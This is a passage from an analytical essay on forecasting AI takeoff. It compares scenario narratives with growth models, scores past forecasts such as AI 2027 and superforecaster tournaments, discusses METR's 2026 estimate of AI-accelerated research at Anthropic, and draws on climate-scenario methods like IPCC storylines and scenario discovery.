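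Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. Another experiment found the opposite effect. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts of things like world population and Chicago's murder rate, and the students who read one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues suggest that the results may conflict because the experiments had different designs, since Schoemaker had no control group, or because of how familiar the students were with the questions.

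Phadnis and colleagues then ran three workshops with experts who were advising US agencies on real transport investments for the next 30 years. Each expert worked through one scenario and then heard about the others. By the end of one workshop, 70 percent of the individual judgments differed from those the experts had given in an online survey a few days earlier, but average confidence rose only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

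Reading a single scenario had a more predictable effect. Among the judgments that changed, 63 percent became more favorable when the investment suited the expert's assigned scenario, compared with 47 percent overall. When the investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69 percent became less favorable. Experts changed only 37 percent of the judgments they had been certain of in the survey. A policymaker who reads only a fast-takeoff story may therefore come to prefer policies suited to one, unless they already held a firm view.

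After seeing several scenarios, experts in the third workshop moved toward more flexible plans. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent. This is probably the most useful result for planners, but it is weaker than it looks because the statistical test treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The workshops also had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

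Tetlock told Edge that scenarios can also reduce hindsight bias, because imagining how events could have gone differently reminds people how uncertain they once were. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining scenarios with probability judgments, so that the stories suggest questions and forecasters estimate how likely each outcome is.

### Formulas against experts

The best-known evidence for formulas comes from Grove and colleagues (2000), who combined 136 studies comparing expert judgment with mechanical prediction in health and human behavior. Mechanical prediction applies a fixed rule to the data, such as a weighted sum of a patient's test scores. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent, and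 the two did about equally well in the rest.

According to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's political experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. Over almost 20 years, the experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome the same chance, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

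These studies support running the model first less strongly than they seem to, because their rules had an advantage that takeoff models lack. A statistician can fit a rule for diagnosing patients to hundreds of cases with known results, then test it on hundreds more. If a symptom doesn't help predict the diagnosis, its weight falls toward zero. No one can fit or test a takeoff model this way, because no takeoff has happened. Forecasters choose many of the most important inputs, so a takeoff model is largely expert judgment with a formula applied to it.

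The formula still has one of the advantages of Grove and colleagues' rules. It gives the same answer for the same inputs, while an expert who is tired or was recently impressed by something may not. Forecasters can also get feedback on parts of a takeoff model. They can predict chip supplies, company revenue or time horizons for the next quarter, find out how wrong they were and adjust. These repeated tests provide much weaker evidence about whether progress will accelerate after AI has replaced the researchers.

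Experts also need feedback. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that about an hour of training improved forecasts by roughly 10 percent, but he compared forecasting to riding a bicycle, which people learn mainly by doing it. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes two forms of the training. One taught probabilistic reasoning, and the other taught scenario development, including best and worst cases, and told forecasters to make their probabilities add up to 100 percent. The second form is a reasonable model for takeoff workshops because it teaches people both to imagine futures and to check that their probabilities are consistent.

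Specialists can occasionally forecast better than generalists over long periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on changes to national borders. Both subjects usually change slowly, so the result is weak evidence that specialists can forecast a sudden acceleration.

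### Splitting a forecast into parts

Takeoff modelers usually estimate several quantities and combine them rather than estimating a date directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, divided human research time by AI's speed-up. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this kind of decomposition with 280 people and ten problems. Some people estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated numbers to multiply together. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people knew little about it, but otherwise it often made estimates worse.

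Decomposition suits takeoff forecasts because they involve extreme and poorly known quantities, but it relies on errors in different parts partly canceling. Suppose a forecaster multiplies five numbers, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. The product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5) if the errors are independent, but by a factor of 32 (2⁵) if the same optimism affects all five. A single forecaster who supplies every input may be closer to the second case.

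MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment also used quantities with known answers, so the researchers could tell when decomposition had failed. Takeoff forecasters can't check their estimates this way. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected a speed-up of 417 because it looked too high, but they might have kept an estimate of 30 even if it was wrong.

### Whether equations persuade

A formula might also convince people who can't judge it. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of research from two abstracts. One abstract had an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. Participants tended to rate that abstract higher, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

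Other evidence suggests the effect is not general. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) tried four times to reproduce an earlier finding that a trivial chart makes claims about a drug more convincing. In their experiments, text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The *AI 2027* readers who assumed its models had generated the story may have given the equations too much credit, but nobody measured whether those readers would have trusted the story less without the equations.

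A direct experiment on takeoff scenarios would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a story, a growth model with charts, a plain list of the same claims, or nothing. Everyone would then estimate the chances of a takeoff lasting less than a year, of several longer takeoffs, and of no takeoff, so researchers could check whether each person's answers added up to 100 percent. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about 140 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

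The same experiment could also test whether experts find it harder to spot a flawed assumption in a story or in a model. The experimenters could plant one error in both, such as leaving out diminishing returns, as the first *AI 2027* timelines models did. In the model, the error would be in an equation. In the story, AI would double the pace of research, and software progress would stay at twice its old rate for years. AI researchers and economists would have an hour to find the weakest assumption in the version they received. The experimenters would then compare the share who found the planted error in each version.

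## How past AI models and narratives have scored

Most of the experiments on stories and formulas dealt with elections, patients or figures that someone could look up. People forecasting AI now have a short track record too, and so far they have mostly underestimated progress.

### Scoring a date, a probability and a trajectory

Predictions are easiest to score when they include a quantity and a date. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would reach 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the best result was 74.5 percent, 10.5 points below the prediction.

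A common way to score a probability is the Brier score,

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. A single score mostly reflects luck, so graders average many.

Lifland and Kokotajlo score a whole trajectory by its pace of progress, which is 1 if events move as fast as in the story and 0.5 if they move half as fast. A simple version divides the actual rise by the predicted one. The best score at publication was 72 percent. The predicted rise was 13 points and the actual rise was 2.5, a pace of 0.19. Another version divides the predicted waiting time by the actual one. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication.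 OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, a pace of about a third.

A pace ratio measures accuracy but not calibration, because it contains no probability. Suppose two people publish the same scenario, but one gives a 90 percent chance that events will move at least that fast and the other gives 20 percent. If events then move at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, both have the same ratio, but their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.04 (lower is better). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, suggests reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which puts its team closer to the second person. On that reading, the team should have expected a pace ratio somewhat below 1.

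### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

In August 2021, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future he found most plausible. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median forecast for AGI at the time was about 2029.

In the story, companies tune large language models into chatbots in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in the story's 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022. The story also has AI assistants finally becoming important in 2026. Coding agents did spread quickly that winter, and by early February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning over $2.5 billion a year, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

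The story's political predictions were less accurate. In it, AI propaganda and censorship play a large part and divide the internet into hostile territories, but nothing on that scale has happened. Kokotajlo was therefore better at predicting what companies would build than how societies would react, although narratives are supposed to be most useful for predicting social reactions.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is hard to score because he gave no probabilities for the individual events, and a reader has to decide whether Cicero, which arrived earlier than predicted, counts as a hit or a miss. There is also a selection problem, since people still discuss the story largely because so much of it came true. A fair test of narratives would also include forgotten stories from 2021.

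### The pace of AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported a 65 percent pace for *AI 2027*. That figure averages over categories of prediction, which gives 58 to 66 percent depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They preferred the lower figure, but the choice of average changes the estimate almost as much as events over the following six months did.

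The predictions varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Time horizons at an 80 percent success rate grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph the team had shared. The speed-up of AI research from AI assistance was only about 17 percent of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that they had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so by the end of the year AI was helping about as much as they had originally thought it was at the start.

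If the pace stays at 65 percent, an event that the story places 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that the story's takeoff would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in chips and staff. But a constant pace is a strange assumption for a takeoff, because progress may speed up as AI improves. Events that lag well behind the story for two years could then overtake it within months.

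They raised the estimate to 75 percent in July 2026 and to between 70 and 90 percent in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names the largest misses:

- **Public attention.** This was the biggest error. The survey that the forecasters had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they think AI has become a much bigger topic and that they picked a poor measure.
- **China.** In the story, the Chinese government has merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. The forecasters saw no sign of this.
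- **Security.** The story's leading company can keep out criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The forecasters doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve that rating, because neither is secure against current AI agents.
- **Research speed-up.** It was still far behind, again partly because the starting estimate had been too high.

Some of the details were more accurate. The story put Chinese AI about six months behind, and one index showed a gap of about four months.

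The rise from 65 percent reflects a change in which predictions were counted, as well as faster progress. For the August grading, the forecasters removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and, with them, the SWE-bench miss that had pulled the average down. They also dropped the 2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace, so the net effect isn't obvious. Dropping expired predictions makes sense, but it means the February and August figures don't measure quite the same thing.

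### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The verdict on the research speed-up reversed in November 2026. METR had a small team at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

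METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only statistical error, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

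METR also guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to share its main conclusions and to disclose that the evidence was missing. Researchers at both organizations were still unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. The 80 percent, which became the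 most influential number in AI forecasting that month, is therefore an expert judgment whose basis readers can't see.

Lifland and colleagues combined the two estimates into an AI-driven acceleration by a factor of 1.7, which they judged to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even their fastest model had given this a probability of less than 4 percent. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. Other informed people did not expect it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

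### How the metric changes the verdict

By autumn 2026, a reader could find support for calling *AI 2027* too fast, about right or too slow. The revenue figures in the table come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Date | Compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of public attention | August 2026 | Far behind |
| All graded quantities | August 2026 | 70–90% of the pace |
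| Revenue of the largest AI company | September 2026 | Ahead, at about $65 billion a year against $38 billion |
| AI-driven acceleration of progress | November 2026 | Five months ahead |

The August average gives weight to many things that a takeoff doesn't need, such as public attention. Acceleration is much closer to the feedback loop at the center of the story, so it is probably the best of the four measures for telling whether a takeoff is starting, though it is also the hardest to measure. Here is what METR's alternative analyses would imply if AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration in each.

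| Analysis | Total acceleration | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 1.08 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.32 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 2.52 |

The main estimate matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. In the analysis that includes other developers' models, AI's contribution is less than half as large, so the five-month lead would shrink and might disappear. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, which would weaken the case for a large acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would leave the case mostly intact.

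The words "twice as fast" can also hide a much larger change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works from the total back to the researchers. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. If only software has sped up, and not training compute, it must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Software research in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

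$$\text{research output} = \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

and with the same computing power, labor has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's rough estimate is 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally.

Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had used a coding uplift of 2 in a simple formula and got 21 months until an automated coder. In that formula, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months and has to reach 19. Starting from an uplift of 10, it only has to grow from 9 to 19, which takes about five months. This isn't a forecast, because coding uplift and research uplift aren't the same. But it shows that the wait depends heavily on the current uplift, which forecasters had to guess and a company may know much better.

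### What the speed-up tests in the growth models

METR's estimate is also the first direct evidence on some of the assumptions in takeoff models. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in AI brought a large increase in labor. On the second link, progress has roughly doubled without computing power holding it back. This counts against economists who think extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra experiments, a view that was one of two readings Whitfill and Wu's data allowed. The shortage of chips could still start to matter later, which Davidson always found more plausible than an immediate limit. The third link looks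 only slightly stronger.

People who doubt that AI's labor caused the acceleration should raise their estimate of the third link instead, since something else would then have made progress easier. They can still argue that the index exaggerates the acceleration, or that it came from a one-time advance, such as better reinforcement learning, that won't repeat.

Davidson concludes that the evidence is strong for an early date but only moderate for an intelligence explosion. A single forecast can easily obscure this distinction, because a model can be wrong about how soon AI automates research and still be right about what happens afterwards. So far, nobody has been able to score predictions about what happens afterwards.

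### A decade's difference from the same equations

The Full Takeoff Model, in which AI gradually takes over research, put AGI around 2040 with Davidson's original 2023 settings. Rerunning the same equations with newer data gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the difference comes from the inputs.

One rerun based on data up to 2024 tested two changes, separately and together. The original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold in two and a half years, while newer estimates put it at about 12-fold a year, or tenfold in 11 months. Updating only the growth rate moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Assuming only that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks moved it from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028.

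Data could correct the error in the growth rate, but the 2.5 percent was a judgment, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 percent. That judgment moved the date further than the data did. Rerunning the model doesn't make the original forecast successful. Someone chose the new inputs after seeing the progress that the old ones had failed to predict, so the new forecast needs to be tested separately.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

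The AI Futures Project has recorded its forecasts more fully than almost anyone else in the field. The table shows median dates for different milestones. The forecasters replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, which is an easier milestone, and by November they were mainly forecasting the superhuman AI researcher.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
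| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (automated coder) | Early 2032 (automated coder) | New model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data and new judgments |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and judgments |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | METR's estimate |

The delay in December 2025 came mostly from the model, which now predicted a smaller research speedup from early AI assistance. The April revision drew on both data and judgment. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and recent AI systems had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo therefore shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the time horizon he thought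 an automated coder would need from three years of work to one. That judgment removed 1.6 doublings, which at four months each account for about six of the roughly 18 months by which his date moved.

In August, the forecasters added coding uplift and revenue as ways to estimate when coding would be automated. They also decided that their dates would assume no deliberate slowdown, so it is unclear how much of the August change comes from that clarification. Kokotajlo then moved his date one month earlier by hand to account for *AI 2027*'s 75 percent pace.

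Kokotajlo had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would also match top experts at virtually everything by the end of that year. They used several methods, but data from one report about one company influenced all of them most.

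Over the longer record, Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved steadily earlier, a pattern that the recent revisions hide. The AI Futures Project records his median as 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. A good forecaster's probabilities shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, because anyone who expects to revise a forecast upward next year should revise it now. If revisions toward earlier and later dates were equally likely, five in a row toward earlier dates would happen about 3 percent of the time. This suggests he adjusted too cautiously to each piece of news. Kokotajlo's median fell much more quickly, from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by the end of 2020, and then stayed within three years of 2027.

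### Adjusting a model's output by hand

In April 2025, one of Lifland's models gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. The group later found mistakes that had made the model's dates too early, and he judged that 2030 looked more accurate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* repeated this judgment in August 2026.

The evidence from November suggests the opposite. An AI that makes all human researchers unnecessary can presumably also do their coding, so if one arrives in 2027, both dates were too late and the adjustment increased the error. Counting 2030 as mid-2030, the model's date will be closer than Lifland's if a superhuman coder arrives before about September 2029. No company is known to have one yet, so the comparison is unresolved, but Lifland's current forecast implies that the model was closer.

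He was right to suspect that the model contained errors, so his reason for adjusting its forecast may still have been good. Those errors made the model's date earlier, but things the model missed, such as how much AI would be helping by late 2026, made the true date earlier too. An unadjusted model that does better because its mistakes offset each other is lucky. A forecaster who allows for unknown mistakes should usually widen the range in both directions, because moving the median later assumes that most of the mistakes made the forecast too early.

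In January 2026, Lifland adjusted the next model's forecasts in both directions. He put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did, again mainly to allow for the unknown. He put AI that matches top experts at virtually everything about a year and a half earlier, for a specific reason that others could examine: the model left out automated chip production and the wider economy. If the November forecast is right, the first adjustment made his forecast worse and the second made it better.

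When the December 2025 model gave later dates than Kokotajlo found natural, he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. His median for AGI, which had been 2027 for two years before *AI 2027*, moved to the end of 2030. Less than a year later, he was back to dates close to his original ones. On the present evidence, his first guess was better than the model's, but one forecaster's good guess is weak support for trusting intuition in general, and Lifland's guess in 2021 was 2060.

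### Superforecasters, researchers and company staff

People who forecast many questions with stated probabilities provide better evidence about calibration. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated long-term risks and forecast events for the next few years. When the institute scored the questions that had come due by 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given about a 2 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists about 9 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.96 and the specialists' was 0.83, both near the worst possible score of 1.

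The institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all subjects. It also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their concern about long-term risks, so the scores can't show which group is right about a takeoff.

Todd found a similar pattern in more recent forecasts, including some that Todd made for a forecasting panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
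|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
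| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel but still expected much slower progress than occurred on the first two questions. Three of Todd's five forecasts fell within the stated intervals. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

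Two mistakes that Todd describes also apply to growth models. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often forecast a point halfway between the fast and slow trends, but progress stayed on the fast one. The halfway forecast described a future that neither trend predicted, and averaging two experts' values in a growth equation has the same problem. The second mistake was reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. At low scores, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so a small early gain can be the start of a very large one.

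Forecasters have overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, and it reached 81. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026. One might conclude from these results that AI progressed faster than expected while the economy behaved as expected. That would fit either a takeoff happening inside a few companies but not visible outside them, or a technology that is less useful than its test scores imply.

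Todd thinks leaders of AI companies did best, if one assumed that what they promised in 6 months would take 6 to 18. He also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. But when progress is surprisingly fast, anyone who predicted fast progress scores well, whatever their method. These forecasters may have understood AI better, or their usual bias may have happened to fit these years. A slowdown in progress would help distinguish these explanations.

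### Who grades, and what nobody has tested

Most of the grades for *AI 2027* come from its own authors. They publish their spreadsheet and name their misses, but they also choose which measures and averages to use and which predictions to drop. Todd relies partly on their figure of 70 to 90 percent when he calls the scenario accurate. An outside grader with rules fixed in advance would be more useful than another self-assessment, even an honest one.

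The number of predictions also makes the record look larger than it is. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when AI improves, so they partly measure the same thing. If *n* predictions have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is about as informative as having

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Twenty predictions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two. Nobody has measured the correlation for *AI 2027*, but a story that gets the overall speed right will get many of its numbers right together.

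The forecasters also rely on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues, Cotra and Davidson all revised their views because of a single METR assessment, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond it. Readers of that assessment still disagreed about how much it showed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people have gone from ignoring the possibility to treating it as the default.

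Grading will probably get harder just as it becomes more important. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models can argue that progress hasn't sped up, apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models, and outsiders need a company's permission to include such models.

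No score so far covers a full takeoff. Graders have only checked predictions about the period before AI replaces human researchers, and growth models and narratives differ most about what comes after that. The first large test is due at the end of 2027, the date by which the AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so it can't be scored if the AI Futures Project succeeds in its campaign for such a slowdown.

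## Deep uncertainty and the evidence from climate and energy scenarios

Climate and energy researchers also advise governments using scenarios that nobody can yet check against outcomes. They have combined stories and models for decades, sometimes starting with the stories and sometimes with the models, and have had time to check some of the results. Energy researchers, for example, have compared old cost forecasts with what the equipment actually cost.

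### Disagreement about the model itself

Under deep uncertainty, experts disagree about the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate from its records roughly how many drivers will crash next year, even though it doesn't know which ones. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), who define deep uncertainty in much the same way, see it, together with the complexity of energy and climate systems, as the reason for using scenarios.

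Takeoff forecasters disagree about which model to use, what probabilities to assign, and how to value the outcomes. The AI Futures Project assumes that better research taste gets more out of the same chips, while Whitfill and Wu treat better judgment as more labor. Forecasters who share a model still choose different inputs, and so get different probabilities. People who agreed on the model and the probabilities could still disagree about how much risk of catastrophe faster economic growth would justify.

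Running a model thousands of times with different inputs addresses only part of deep uncertainty, because every run uses the same equations. Disagreement about the equations calls for several models, and modeling cannot settle disagreements about values. The depth of uncertainty also varies within a single scenario. A forecaster can estimate next year's chip production from factories already under construction, but has much less evidence about what happens after AI replaces human researchers.

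### Storylines first at the IPCC

The best-known narrative-first method in climate research is story-and-simulation, which Alcamo (2001) set out in *Scenarios as tools for international environmental assessments* for the European Environment Agency. Experts and people affected by a policy first write storylines. Modelers turn each storyline into inputs and run their models, and the writers revise the storylines using the results. The two groups repeat this until the storylines and the numbers agree.

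The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, also began with storylines for its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000. The four storylines differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and in whether it put economic development or the environment first. Once the teams had settled the main features of each storyline, they used six models to turn the storylines into 40 quantified scenarios.

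The IPCC considered this use of several models an innovation. The storylines had an average of about ten sets of numbers each, so readers could see that the text alone didn't determine the emissions. When a team uses only one model, readers can't see this, because the numbers look like the only possible reading of the story.

Translating words into numbers also requires judgments that are easy to miss. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls storyline development subjective and gives the example of the word "region", which one modeler may take to mean a group of countries and another a single province. The choice can greatly change what the storyline implies for a particular place.

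Rozenberg, Guivarch and colleagues (2014) point out in *Building SSPs for climate policy analysis* that all of the IPCC's scenarios assumed no policies to reduce emissions. Researchers could therefore use them as a baseline, adding a policy and measuring the difference.

### Testing the storylines

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested the IPCC's four storylines with cross-impact balance analysis, which scores how well each part of a scenario fits with the others. They found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented one type of future, in which development depends heavily on carbon. The IPCC's writers had therefore neglected an internally consistent future that climate policymakers had good reason to worry about.

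Schweizer's doctoral research used an earlier version of the test. In the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer explains that some of the IPCC's scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable situations that would tend to change. Very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the underlying judgments.

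A group of low-emission scenarios called A1T became much more consistent when Schweizer strengthened the assumed influence of global environmental policy on energy systems. The IPCC's set officially contained no policies to reduce emissions, so these scenarios may have depended partly on policies the set left out. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had a similar problem when they discovered they had never settled whether their dates allowed for a government slowdown.

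However, a scenario can be consistent without being probable. Schweizer notes that global emissions had recently been following the highest rates the IPCC considered, but a few years of growth can't confirm a century-long storyline.

The test would need careful interpretation for AI. A takeoff is a transition, so a good takeoff story should contain conditions that push one another to change. A low score for the world halfway through a takeoff might mean only that the situation wouldn't last. The low score would be more worrying if the scenario kept that world unchanged for ten years.

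Ranking futures by consistency can also produce a list of near-copies, because changing one minor detail in a consistent future often leaves it consistent. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) expected the method to be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and more useful if researchers combined it with techniques that keep the scenarios diverse.

### Finding scenarios in a set of model runs

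Scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert described in a 2010 paper, is a model-first method. Analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times over wide ranges of inputs and mark the runs that matter, such as those in which a policy fails. An algorithm then searches for the simplest set of conditions that picks out the marked runs. Those conditions become the scenario, and a writer can build a story around them. Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* lists uses in climate policy and water management.

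Analysts judge a set of conditions mainly by its coverage and density. Coverage is the share of all marked runs that meet the conditions. Density is the share of marked runs among all runs that meet the conditions. Analysts also prefer sets with fewer conditions, because people find them easier to understand and remember.

Suppose a takeoff model produces 1,000 runs, and takeoff lasts less than a year in 200 of them. These counts are invented:

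| Conditions | Runs that meet them | Fast takeoffs among those runs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| Strong feedback and short training cycles | 200 | 150 | 75% | 75% |
| Strong feedback, short training cycles and plentiful chips | 100 | 90 | 45% | 90% |

Each added condition raises density and lowers coverage. A government that wants early warning should probably watch for strong feedback alone, because that catches 180 of the 200 fast takeoffs, even though more than half of its alarms would be false. Someone writing a story about a fast takeoff could use all three conditions, which nearly always produce one, but readers might then overlook the 110 fast takeoffs that happen without all three.

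Density depends on how the analyst samples the inputs, so it can't be read as a probability. In the example, 200 of the strong-feedback runs have long training cycles, and 30 of those are fast. If the analyst had sampled twice as many of these long-cycle runs, 600 runs would have strong feedback and 210 of them would be fast. The density of the strong-feedback condition would fall from 45 to 35 percent, although nothing in the model or the world had changed.

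### Five climate futures from 286 scenarios

Rozenberg and colleagues tried this approach on the climate scenarios that were to replace the IPCC's set from 2000. The new framework had five categories, based on how hard it would be to reduce emissions and how hard to adapt to climate change. Normally, experts would have written a storyline for each category first. Rozenberg and colleagues objected that experts often can't tell in advance which factors matter, or even whether a factor helps or hurts. Cities are vulnerable to floods and heat waves, for instance, and rural areas to drought, so it is hard to guess whether urbanization makes adaptation easier or harder.

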